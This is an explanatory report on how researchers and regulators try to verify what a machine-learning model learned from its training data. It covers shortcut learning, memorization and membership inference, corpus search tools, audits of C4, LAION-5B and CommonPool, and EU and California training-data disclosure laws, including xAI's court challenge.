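# Verifying what a learning system has learned from its training data

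## What it means to ask what a model has learned

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its abilities from examples instead of hand-written rules. Its developers gather a training corpus, the text, images or other material that the model will learn from. They then run a procedure that adjusts the model's weights, the many numbers inside it, until its outputs fit the examples. The weights hold whatever the model has learned. Verifying what it has learned requires evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. A novelist might want such evidence because she suspects that a company used her books, and a hospital might want it to check whether a diagnostic program bases its diagnoses on the lungs. This evidence is hard to get by inspecting the corpus or the weights directly. A modern corpus is too large for anyone to read, and many developers keep theirs secret. The weights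 are a very long list of unlabeled numbers.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

Two older cases from image recognition show why a good test score does not establish what a model has learned. The first involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs that researchers used for years to compare image classifiers. One classifier, of an older design than the neural networks behind today's AI, found horses about as well as a neural network did, scoring 80.5 against 81.6 on a 100-point scale. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, made heatmaps showing which pixels had counted most in each program's decisions. The neural network's heatmap was brightest on the horse and rider, while the older classifier's was brightest on a small tag in the lower left corner that gave the source of the photograph.

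About a fifth of the horse pictures carried such a tag, and nobody had noticed it for almost a decade. The classifier missed a horse it had found before when the team cut out the tag, and its answer changed from car to horse when they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari. The neural network did not rely on the tag, but to recognise aeroplanes it partly used the padding that software had added around the edges of the pictures.

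In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a harder case, in which no single mark revealed what the network had learned. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from three American hospital systems. A network trained on images from two of them, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two. AUC here is the chance that the network ranks a random pneumonia image above a random image without pneumonia, so guessing would score 0.5. On images from the third system, in Indiana, the AUC fell to 0.815, a rough estimate because that set had only 39 pneumonia cases.

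The network was probably using the hospital as a cue. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, against about 1% of the NIH images, and a rule that sorted images by hospital alone scored 0.861. A separate network could identify the hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from those two systems, helped by the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the frame. This showed that the cue was available, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that, the team built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from elsewhere. The scores changed to 0.899 and 0.641 when almost all the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai. The network's use of the cue is still an inference, but a well-supported one. *AI for radiographic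 COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* later reported the same failure in COVID-19 detectors, which lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals.

These cases are old, but the same difficulty remains. The X-ray network had about 7 million weights, while a small language model now has billions. Researchers name the difficulty after Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to the posture of whoever asked the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises the same objection to a new tool for explaining models, because the tool's success confirms that an output is correct but doesn't show how the output came about. In both older cases, the researchers had the training images but still needed experiments on the model to find out which features of those images mattered.

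### From corpus to weights

A language model learns by predicting text. Software first splits the training text into tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. The model takes in a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. It repeats this on more text an enormous number of times.

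Training pushes up the log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a text. Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short phrase the probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, which has a natural logarithm of about −4.6. If more training raises the last two probabilities to 0.4 and 0.2, the product becomes 0.04 and the log-likelihood rises to about −3.2. Researchers usually divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens so that they can compare texts of different lengths.

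Developers train models in stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), they first pretrain a model on huge amounts of varied material to give it a broad base of information, then refine it in post-training with example answers and rewards for good outputs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives the quantities for a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its data and intermediate versions as well as the finished weights. Pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Another 100 billion followed, chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, and then 50 or 100 billion more to teach the model to handle long documents. Post-training began with worked examples, went on to pairs of better and worse answers, and ended with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check. Someone who searched only the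 pretraining text would miss all the post-training data, and the *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing share of recent gains to post-training and to extra computing when the model is used.

The weights keep no readable list of what went in, partly because training mixes documents together. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) studies one late stage in the training of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model from the same institute. Each update in that stage drew on 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and adjusted the weights once for all of them together, so no weight belongs to any one document. Later updates also write over earlier ones. Documents that the team inserted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most about a fifth of their initial effect by the end.

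A model also has too little room to store all its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random strings, which have no general pattern to learn, so anything the models retained must be memory of the particular data. They found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds for larger models, one with 7 billion weights can store roughly 3 gigabytes. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the pretraining text of the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 comes to 23.7 terabytes. That is more than 7,000 times as much, and text cannot be compressed nearly that far. Morris and colleagues also found that once the data exceed a model's capacity, the model memorizes less of particular texts and learns general patterns instead. Most documents have little chance of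 being memorized anyway, because the model sees them so few times. The 1B and 7B versions of OLMo 2, for example, went through their 4-trillion-token pretraining mix once, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026).

### What a model can absorb

A model could learn several quite different things from a single document. Consider, as an invented example, a hospital pharmacy leaflet about a fictional drug called zorvadine. The leaflet warns patients taking zorvadine not to eat grapefruit, shows how to calculate a dose from body weight, and repeatedly tells readers to ask a pharmacist when in doubt.

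One thing a model can learn is the exact wording of a text, which is called verbatim memory. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) distinguishes memorization, where the weights store the text in some form, from extraction, where the model reproduces it. Not everything a model has memorized can be extracted. By the usual standard, a match must be at least 50 tokens long, or about 37 words, to count as evidence, because shorter matches may be coincidence. Text that a model repeats from the user's prompt is not evidence about its training.

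Factual knowledge is less closely tied to the wording of a source. A model that has learned about the grapefruit can state the fact in words that appear nowhere in the leaflet. Skills are even less tied to a particular source. The dose calculation is ordinary arithmetic, which a model can learn from any number of sources. Morris and colleagues give the example of asking a model for 2 to the power of 100. It may answer correctly because the answer was in its data or because it can multiply. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) offers evidence that models draw on their data differently for facts and for reasoning. The study estimated how much each pretraining document influenced an answer, and found that models relied more on individual documents for factual answers and drew on a more general set of documents when they reasoned.

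The last is disposition, a tendency that shows up across many subjects, such as sending people to a pharmacist. Rewards in post-training can create one directly, and in some experiments a model picked up a trait from data that looked harmless. A disposition has no fixed wording, so there may be no phrase to search for.

### One leaflet, three questions

Saying that a model learned from an item can mean that the item was in its training data, that it left a trace in the model, or that it caused a particular behaviour. People often confuse these claims and treat evidence for one as evidence for another. Suppose a developer's corpus contains one copy of a leaflet that warns against taking zorvadine with grapefruit, along with forty web pages that give the same warning in other words. When asked about zorvadine, the finished model warns against grapefruit.

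The leaflet was in the data, and a search of the corpus would find it. But whether a text is in the data depends on what counts as the same text. If the developer had deleted the leaflet but left in a copy from a pharmacy's website with a few words changed, a search for the exact text would find nothing, and the model might still be able to recite it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained models, collected 50-token passages that the models could finish word for word from the first half, deleted those passages from the data, and trained again from scratch. The new models still completed about 40% of them. Near-copies and shorter overlapping fragments explained many of these, and some passages were simply predictable, such as counting sequences. With a stricter filter that also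 removed partial matches, about 1% remained.

Did the leaflet leave a trace? That calls for a comparison with models that never saw it. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the quantity as a difference between two averages:

memorization of *x* = (average score on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average score on *x* of models trained without *x*)

Banaei and colleagues came close to this ideal with a real model. They repeated the 50-billion-token late stage of OLMo 2 1B with the same data in the same order, except for some documents they swapped in. A coin flip decided which document of each matched pair to insert. The institute's released model, which had not trained on these documents, served as the reference model. Among documents new to the model, one exposure raised the log-likelihood by 0.022 per token relative to the partner left out, which makes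 each token about 2% more probable. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs.

So a trace exists on average. Membership inference tries to detect it for a single document, by judging from a model's behaviour whether the document was in its training corpus. Suppose a test gives four training texts the scores 8, 7, 6 and 5, and four other texts the scores 9, 4, 3 and 1. If the tester flags everything above 4.5, the true-positive rate, the share of training texts that the test catches, is 100%. The false-positive rate, the share of other texts that it wrongly flags, is 25%. AUC, which needs no cut-off, is the chance that a random training text outscores a random other text. Here it is 0.75, because that happens in 12 of the 16 possible pairs. If the tester allows no false positives, the cut-off must be at least 9, and the test catches none of the training texts.

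The real documents gave a similar result. The AUC was a respectable 0.767, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the basic test caught only 3.8% of the inserted documents. If 200 texts in a pool of 100,000 had been in the training data, such a test would find about 8 of them and wrongly flag nearly 1,000 others. Related material can also raise a text's likelihood. Scientific papers that the team never inserted became more probable, by 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on other papers of the same kind. In the leaflet's case, a faint trace probably exists, but nobody could confidently attribute it to this leaflet.

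The leaflet almost certainly did not cause the warning, since a model trained without it would still have the forty web pages. If the leaflet had been the only source, it probably would have caused the warning. This kind of causation is the effect of one training example on how the model handles something else, which *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) calls cross-influence. When the training data contains copies, the effect is hard to divide among them. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) trained 1,000 versions of a small language model on different random halves of a set of questions and answers. When an answer had near-duplicates in the set, each record's effect on the model's prediction of that same record was about a third as large as for unique records, yet the models reproduced those answers about five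 times as closely.

Retraining a large model without one document would show that document's effect, but it takes too much computation to do routinely. Training-data attribution tries to estimate the effect from a model that already exists. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, tested such methods on a model they had taught invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. TRAK, a well-known method, recovered about 90% of those documents when each fact appeared in a single document, but under 10% when it appeared in fifty. The methods were partly at fault, since two changes to the calculation raised recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points across several of them. Still, the standard versions did badly when many documents stated the same fact, which is normal on the web.

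People who want to verify what a model has learned disagree about how to do it. Supporters of open data would let anyone search the training corpus. Lawmakers in the European Union and California require developers to publish a summary of the training data, but not the data itself. Many auditors would rather test the finished model, since that is what people use. Others want the training run to produce records that an outsider can use to check that a particular model was trained on a particular corpus. Some would have domain experts, such as clinicians or archivists, choose the data before training begins.

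## The view that the training data should be open to search

Supporters of open training data argue that the corpus is better evidence than the finished model's behaviour. Someone who can search the corpus can find a document, see which website it came from and count the copies, whereas someone who tests the model has to infer what lay behind its outputs. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues point out in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) that training text is in the same ordinary language as a model's output, so people can measure and describe both in the same ways.

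Supporters can also point to what searches have found. Outside researchers examined three widely used datasets that their makers had filtered before release, and found problems the makers had missed or mentioned only in general terms. Anyone who doubted the findings could check them against the data. LAION (2024), a German nonprofit whose image dataset was the subject of the most damaging audit, still calls openness "the most effective and safe" approach, because it lets anyone inspect the data and help correct them.

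### Searching trillions of tokens

The simplest search looks for identical documents. Comparing every document with every other would take too long, so software calculates a short code, called a hash, from each text. Identical texts get the same code, so duplicates show up as repeated codes. Elazar and colleagues did this for ten corpora and found that about half of the documents in two of them were duplicates. One was LAION-2B-en, a set of English image captions in which the words "Front Cover" appeared about a million times.

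A single changed comma produces a different hash, so this method misses near-copies. Software can catch these by cutting each document into overlapping runs of words and measuring what share of the runs two documents have in common. "Avoid grapefruit while taking zorvadine" and "avoid grapefruit when taking zorvadine" have six different two-word runs between them and share two, so they score one third. Two long leaflets that differed by one word would score close to 1. Near-copies are common even in cleaned data. The web corpus C4 has no exact duplicates, because its makers removed them, but Elazar and colleagues noticed that suspiciously many of its documents had exactly the same length. Some were pages from a phone-lookup site, made from one template with a different number in each.

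Counting phrases takes more ingenuity. A table with the count of every five-token phrase in a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens would fill 28 terabytes, and longer phrases would need far more. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, avoid the table by using a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Suppose the whole corpus is the line "take the pill with water not the pill with juice". It has ten words, so there are ten places to start reading, and sorting them gives this list:

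| Row | Starts at word | Text from there to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | juice |
| 2 | 6 | not the pill with juice |
| 3 | 8 | pill with juice |
| 4 | 3 | pill with water not the pill with juice |
| 5 | 1 | take the pill with water not the pill with juice |
| 6 | 7 | the pill with juice |
| 7 | 2 | the pill with water not the pill with juice |
| 8 | 5 | water not the pill with juice |
| 9 | 9 | with juice |
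| 10 | 4 | with water not the pill with juice |

The suffix array is the middle column. All occurrences of a phrase are in adjacent rows, so "the pill", which takes up rows 6 and 7, occurs twice, at words 7 and 2. A program can find those rows without reading the whole list. It checks a row in the middle, determines whether the phrase comes earlier or later in the alphabet, and repeats this with the half that remains. Since each check halves the list, searching a trillion entries takes only about 40 checks.

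Infini-gram needs 7 bytes of storage per token. It indexed a 1.4-trillion-token corpus in about two days on one large computer, and could then count a phrase of any length in under 20 milliseconds on average. Its indexes cover 5 trillion tokens from four public corpora.

Searches for patterns are less accurate than searches for fixed phrases. Elazar and colleagues searched for anything shaped like an email address or a phone number, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand. In the largest corpus, 92 of the 100 email matches were real addresses, but only 66 of the phone matches were real numbers. They estimated that this corpus held about 200 million email addresses.

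### Matching an answer to the corpus

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, turned infini-gram into a tool for model users. When the language model OLMo 2 32B answers a question, OLMoTrace highlights the parts of the answer that appear word for word in the model's training data and shows the documents that contain them. It searches all 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) from pretraining through post-training.

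OLMoTrace first finds the longest match that starts at each token of the answer. Suppose the model writes "the pill with milk" and its corpus is the line about the pill. That phrase is not in the sorted list, but it would fall between rows 6 and 7, which both begin with "the pill with". No other row can share a longer opening with it, so the longest match is those three words. OLMoTrace discards matches that lie inside longer ones or run past the end of a sentence. Of the rest, it keeps those least likely to occur by chance, judging by their length and the rarity of their words. For an answer of about 450 tokens, it keeps 23 matches. It then fetches up to ten documents for each match, merges any that overlap, and ranks the documents by how closely their vocabulary fits the question and the answer. The process takes about four and a half seconds.

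A match does not show that a document caused the answer, and Liu and colleagues warn users not to read it that way. OLMoTrace compares texts and does not examine the model's weights. In one of the team's examples, the model solved a problem from an American mathematics competition, and one line of its working, which calculates the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, appeared word for word in the post-training data. The match would look the same whether the model had memorized that line or learned the method. The tool could also mislead users about the zorvadine leaflet. If the model's warning happened to repeat a phrase from the leaflet, OLMoTrace would display the leaflet but not the web pages that gave the same warning in other words.

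OLMoTrace can also miss a source that is in the corpus. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on program code with renamed variables. It did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points below a rival method on a measure of how highly the true source was ranked, because each new name broke up the match. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used the same kind of matching on moral judgements by OLMo 2 32B and found little overlap with the training text. About 86% of the matching tokens were in the model's reasoning and only about 1% were in the decision. Decisions are short, which probably explains part of the gap, but the matches still did little to explain why the model decided as it did.

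### Three audits

C4 is a corpus of 365 million English web pages, used to train Google's T5 and other models. Its makers had published the program that builds it, but running it cost thousands of dollars. Dodge, Sap and colleagues built the corpus for *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and counted how much of the text came from each website. The largest source was Google's patent site, which includes some machine-translated text, and about 34 million tokens came from US military websites. They also searched the corpus for the contents of standard tests and found about a quarter of the reference answers for one summarization test, so a model trained on C4 could score well on that test by recalling them.

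The most troubling finding could not have come from searching C4 alone, because it concerned pages that had been removed. C4's makers had thrown out every page containing any word from a list of "bad" words. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version that had not gone through this filter, using a program that guesses the dialect of a text. They estimated that the filter had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. These figures are rough, since the program had learned the dialects from tweets. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% fell into groups that were mainly sexual, and other groups covered medicine, science and law.

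The team also searched C4 for a possible explanation of one model's behaviour. The model, which was based on T5, linked Jewish people with good qualities more often than it did Arab people. In C4, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". Dodge and colleagues said they had not shown that this difference caused the model's behaviour.

After the audit, the team made C4 much easier to examine by putting three versions online, two of them without the word filter, and adding a search page and a forum for reporting problems. They also advised against filtering future corpora with lists of banned words. They planned to keep the search page running only until the end of 2021, but infini-gram's public search page later covered C4.

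LAION-5B is a list of 5.8 billion links to images on the web, with a caption for each. Developers used parts of it to train image generators, including Stable Diffusion. According to Fortune (2023), a researcher who had seen suspicious keywords in the captions of a public dataset alerted David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied abuse online. Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reports his subsequent search of LAION-5B for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The search covered more than 32 million entries and focused on images that LAION's own software had tagged as unsafe, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

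Thiel mainly used Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which gives similar pictures similar codes and so can recognise a resized copy. It compares those codes with child-protection groups' lists of known abuse images. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* explains that this spared the researchers from viewing the images. The search found 3,226 suspected images, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*. LAION's own filters for illegal material, which it ran before releasing the dataset, had missed these images.

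LAION withdrew the dataset as soon as it learned of the report. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after checking the links against 16.2 million hashes from two child-protection groups and about 3,000 more from Thiel. It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008. Human Rights Watch (2024) had found personal photographs of 720 Australian and Brazilian children in the dataset, and LAION removed some of those too.

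LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. Thiel's report called its own count a "significant undercount", partly because lists of known images are incomplete and many pictures had gone offline, according to IT World Canada. Both could be right, because LAION's limit covers only images that child-protection groups already knew about. LAION's clean-up could not correct the copies that other people had made or remove what models had already learned from the old links.

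DataComp CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B, has 12.8 billion images with captions. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched a random 0.1% of it for personal information. They used software to read text in the images and flag names, card numbers and similar details, then checked the flagged items by hand because the software was often wrong. They found credit cards, passports and birth certificates, some of them children's. Scaling up from the sample, they estimated that CommonPool contains at least 136,000 images of résumés of people with an online presence.

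CommonPool's makers blurred faces automatically to protect people, but the audit estimated that the blurring misses at least 100 million faces. The team also found 139 images that showed a face and gave someone's full name along with a religion, race or sexual orientation, and the software had marked faces for blurring in only 119 of them.

Hong and colleagues mainly want lawmakers to rethink the exemptions that some privacy laws make for "publicly available" information. Recalling CommonPool itself would be difficult, since people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. The claim that anyone can repeat such an audit also needs qualifying. When the team downloaded its sample in April 2025, 21.4% of the links failed, so the team could not check all the data that a model might have been trained on two years earlier.

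### Datasheets

Some important facts about a dataset are not in the data. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, in which its makers answer standard questions about how and why they made it, including what each item represents, how they acquired it and how they intend people to use the dataset. A search cannot show whether the people in a photograph agreed to its use, or how much the workers who labelled it earned. It also cannot show what the makers threw away, which mattered a great deal in C4.

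In CommonPool's datasheet, its makers warned that it was "highly likely that there is sensitive data in the dataset" and said they intended it for academic research, not commercial products. A search of the data could not have revealed that intention. But it took an audit to find the passports, and the dataset's licence still allowed commercial use. Elazar and colleagues add that some datasheet questions suit small, labelled datasets better than a scrape of the web, and they call for documentation designed for large corpora. A datasheet is also the developer's own account, so it cannot replace independent evidence.

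### Who publishes the data, and why others refuse

Few developers of language models publish all their training data. The Allen Institute for AI does so for its OLMo models, including Olmo 3. Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in 2025, comes with the code for rebuilding its training corpus. LAION points out that many models called open, such as Llama, Mistral and Gemma, have public weights but not public data. Claude and Gemini have neither public weights nor public data.

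Copyright is one reason developers keep training data closed. Publishing a corpus usually means giving away other people's work. Elazar and colleagues found that the longest document in two of their ten corpora was an entire encyclopedia of the social sciences, 28 million tokens long. They could find it because the corpora were open, which also meant that anyone could copy the encyclopedia for free. LAION and CommonPool avoid part of the problem by publishing links instead of images, although links stop working. Developers also fear lawsuits. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* that a company may rationally prefer a small penalty for disclosing too little to a copyright lawsuit over what it disclosed.

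Making training data searchable can both protect and harm privacy. LAION once offered a search tool so that people could find their pictures and ask for their removal, but Hong and colleagues note that it could equally help someone gather information about another person. A searchable corpus brings together details that are hard to find when they are scattered across the web. Supporters of openness can reply that keeping a dataset private does not undo the collection of the data. The Register reports that an artist found photographs from her surgery in LAION-5B. If the dataset had been private, developers could still have trained on the photographs, and she would probably never have known.

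LAION-5B also shows how an open dataset can help criminals, since the original list of links could lead people to illegal images. LAION complains that it heard about Stanford's findings from a journalist only a day before they came out, when normal practice with a security flaw is to warn the maintainer first. People who want the new version must state their affiliation and agree to use the data for research. LAION also removed tens of millions of other links, so that nobody could identify the illegal ones by comparing the two lists. These measures reduce the danger but don't affect existing copies of the original list.

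Companies also regard how they choose and prepare data as a competitive advantage, and Shen and colleagues accept that giving access could reveal their methods. Publishing data can also bring bad publicity. Auditors could examine LAION-5B and CommonPool because both were public, while a company that kept similar images on its own servers would have avoided the scrutiny and the headlines. Hong and colleagues admit that audits like theirs could make developers more secretive, but argue that developers were already saying little about their data.

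Access need not be all or nothing. Shen and colleagues separate it into grades and ask what people could check with each:

| Access | What it allows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no lookup | Checking whether a particular book, name or test question is in the data | The person asking has to trust the answer |
| Samples | Seeing what the data look like and, with a large random sample, judging whom they represent | Rare material is easy to miss |
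| Full access | All the searches and audits described above | It raises the copyright, privacy and business objections in full |

A lookup would be enough for a novelist who suspects that a company used her books, and it would not give her anyone else's text. Shen and colleagues report that no current law requires even a lookup. The lookup would also have to recognise near-copies, or it could miss books that were used.

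The harder problem is that the developer runs the lookup, and Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can confirm its answers without the actual training data. A regulator with full access could test the answers in private, which would meet many of the objections to publishing the corpus. But an auditor can search only the data the developer hands over, and omissions are very hard to detect without already knowing what to look for.

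## The view that a public summary is enough

A public summary is a developer's published description of its training data. It names the main sources, gives rough quantities and explains how the developer collected and cleaned the material, but it does not include the data or list every work. The European Union and California require one. Supporters think it gives outsiders enough information to start investigating and spares companies the copyright, privacy and business problems of making the whole dataset searchable.

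The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the EU requirement as a balance between giving copyright holders and others with "legitimate interests" enough information to exercise their rights and letting developers keep their trade secrets. The level of detail therefore depends on the type of source. If the summary names a public collection of books, a novelist who suspects that a company used her work can search that collection for her titles. If it mentions books licensed from publishers, she can ask her own publisher. A website owner can look up the name of the company's crawler, the program that collects web pages, and check the site's visitor records for it. These checks narrow the search but don't prove that the company trained on a particular work.

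### A list of every work

A complete list of copyrighted works would help the novelist more, but it may be impossible to compile. That was the main objection to AB 412, a California bill that Assembly Member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025. An early version would have required developers to track and disclose every registered copyrighted work they had used. In *California's A.B. 412*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Mullin (2025) called this "an impossible standard" that could crush startups and leave AI to the largest companies. One difficulty is that a web page seldom states who owns each passage on it and may quote a novel at length without naming it. To find every such passage, a developer would need a copy of every registered work to compare with its corpus.

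The bill later moved away from a complete list. AGORA's *California AB 412 (Use of copyrighted material in Generative AI)* (2025) reproduces the text as it stood that July. Developers would have had to document the works they knew they had used and make "reasonable efforts" to identify others. A copyright owner could also have sent the developer a fingerprint of a work, a short code that changes little when someone slightly alters the text or picture. The developer would then have had 30 days to say whether the work was probably in its data, and could have owed at least $1,000 for each day it was late. The bill exempted models whose developers publish all the training data free of charge.

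This was close to the yes-or-no lookup that no current law requires, and the fingerprints would have caught many near-copies. Mullin's objection is also weaker against this version, because the owner supplies the work and the developer only has to look for it. At a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, Bauer-Kahan defended the bill as giving owners "a right to know" and accepted amendments that removed much of its technical language. In June 2026 the bill still included a process for copyright holders to learn whether a developer had used their work, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026). It has not become law, and the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 412* (2026) records that a committee held it back on 13 August 2026.

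### What the two laws require

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini, to publish a summary of their training content. Open-source developers must do this too. Providers write the summary by filling in a template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) calls a "common minimal baseline".

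The template has three parts. The first covers general information, including the types of content developers used and the amount of each within broad ranges. In the second, on sources, developers must name the large public datasets, describe the private ones, and disclose whether they trained on data from their own users or on synthetic data generated by AI models. For material scraped from the web, they must name their crawlers, give the dates of collection and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Smaller companies may list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The third part covers processing, including how developers respected copyright owners' limits on text mining and how they removed illegal content.

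The list of domains is the most specific item in the template. It is more useful to a newspaper, whose articles are mostly on one large website, than to the novelist. Her own site could be among the 90% of domains that the list leaves out, and pirated copies of her books could be on sites she has never heard of.

The duty began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer that trains a model further must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data change it significantly. A company that adapts someone else's model only has to describe the data it added, so a reader may have to read several summaries to learn about one product.

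California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released to Californians since the start of 2022, whether or not people pay for them. The law counts testing and fine-tuning as training, according to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, so a summary that described only the pretraining text would be incomplete. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the twelve topics that developers must address:

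- the sources or owners of the datasets
- how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- how many data points they contain, in general ranges if necessary
- what types of data they contain
- whether they include material under copyright, trademark or patent
- whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information
- whether they include aggregate consumer information
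- how and why the developer cleaned or modified them
- when the developer collected the data
- when it first used them
- whether it used synthetic data

The law requires a "high-level summary" but doesn't specify how general it may be. A commentary on the website of the law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup raises the question of whether a developer could satisfy the first topic by listing its sources without matching them to datasets. If so, a company that bought its data through a broker might name the broker and disclose almost nothing about where the data came from. The law also sets no penalty of its own. California would probably have to enforce it through its general law against unfair competition, according to the newsletter article *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026).

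### xAI's challenge

xAI, the company that makes the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), it asked a federal court to suspend the law while the case continued.

xAI's main argument concerns trade secrets. It claims that the sources and size of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are secret, and it uses legal data to show the harm of disclosure. Many developers train on documents from courts' own websites, but a developer might also use a less obvious source, such as Justia, and get a better model. If that developer had to name the source, its competitors would get the same data. The US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation. xAI argues that a trade secret is property whose value depends on secrecy, so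 forcing a company to publish one amounts to taking it.

xAI also argued that the law violates its freedom of speech by compelling it to publish information, and that this does little for consumers, who care more about how a model performs than about its datasets. The company says it already publishes test results, including tests for political bias. It would rather have people judge the finished model than its ingredients.

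Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret but found xAI's claim too general, as PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) explains. xAI had argued from hypothetical cases. It had conceded that many companies' datasets overlap, and had not alleged that its own were unique, unusually large or small, or cleaned in a distinctive way.

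On free speech, Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, which the Constitution protects less strongly. California has to show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and demands no more than necessary. He pointed out that someone might want to know whether a model had trained on certain medical data before relying on the model for a medical purpose. He wrote that it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. But he found that xAI had "a distinct possibility" of winning this part of the case, and that further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use for important decisions.

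xAI took the refusal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It argued there that "consumer curiosity" is not enough to justify the law, according to MLex's *California training data disclosure law unconstitutional, xAI tells US appeals court* (2026). California called the summaries "classic commercial speech" that helps people choose between products, as MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026) reports. At the hearing on 18 November 2026, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where its power to demand information ends. Popular AI found no published decision as of 28 November, and the law remains in force in the meantime. The appeal concerns only whether to suspend it, but Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, warns that the case could set a precedent that overturns or weakens transparency laws across the United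 States.

The trade-secret argument depends on how much detail the law requires. The day after it sued, xAI published a short disclosure that it says reveals no trade secrets, but it worries that California will demand more. If a disclosure like that is enough, the law threatens no secrets, but it also does little for the novelist. OpenAI's Californian summary shows how little a company may disclose. According to *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026), it lists publicly available internet material, licensed datasets, synthetic data and data from users and human labellers. Popular AI reports that it groups the data for all of OpenAI's systems together and dates the start of collection to around 2018.

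### Grading the summaries

The EU summaries are easier to compare, because all developers must use the same template. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out 242 checks, called metrics, for grading them. Thirty concern the document as a whole, such as whether it follows the template and is easy to open. The rest concern the template's sections, including 46 on scraped data and 14 on user data.

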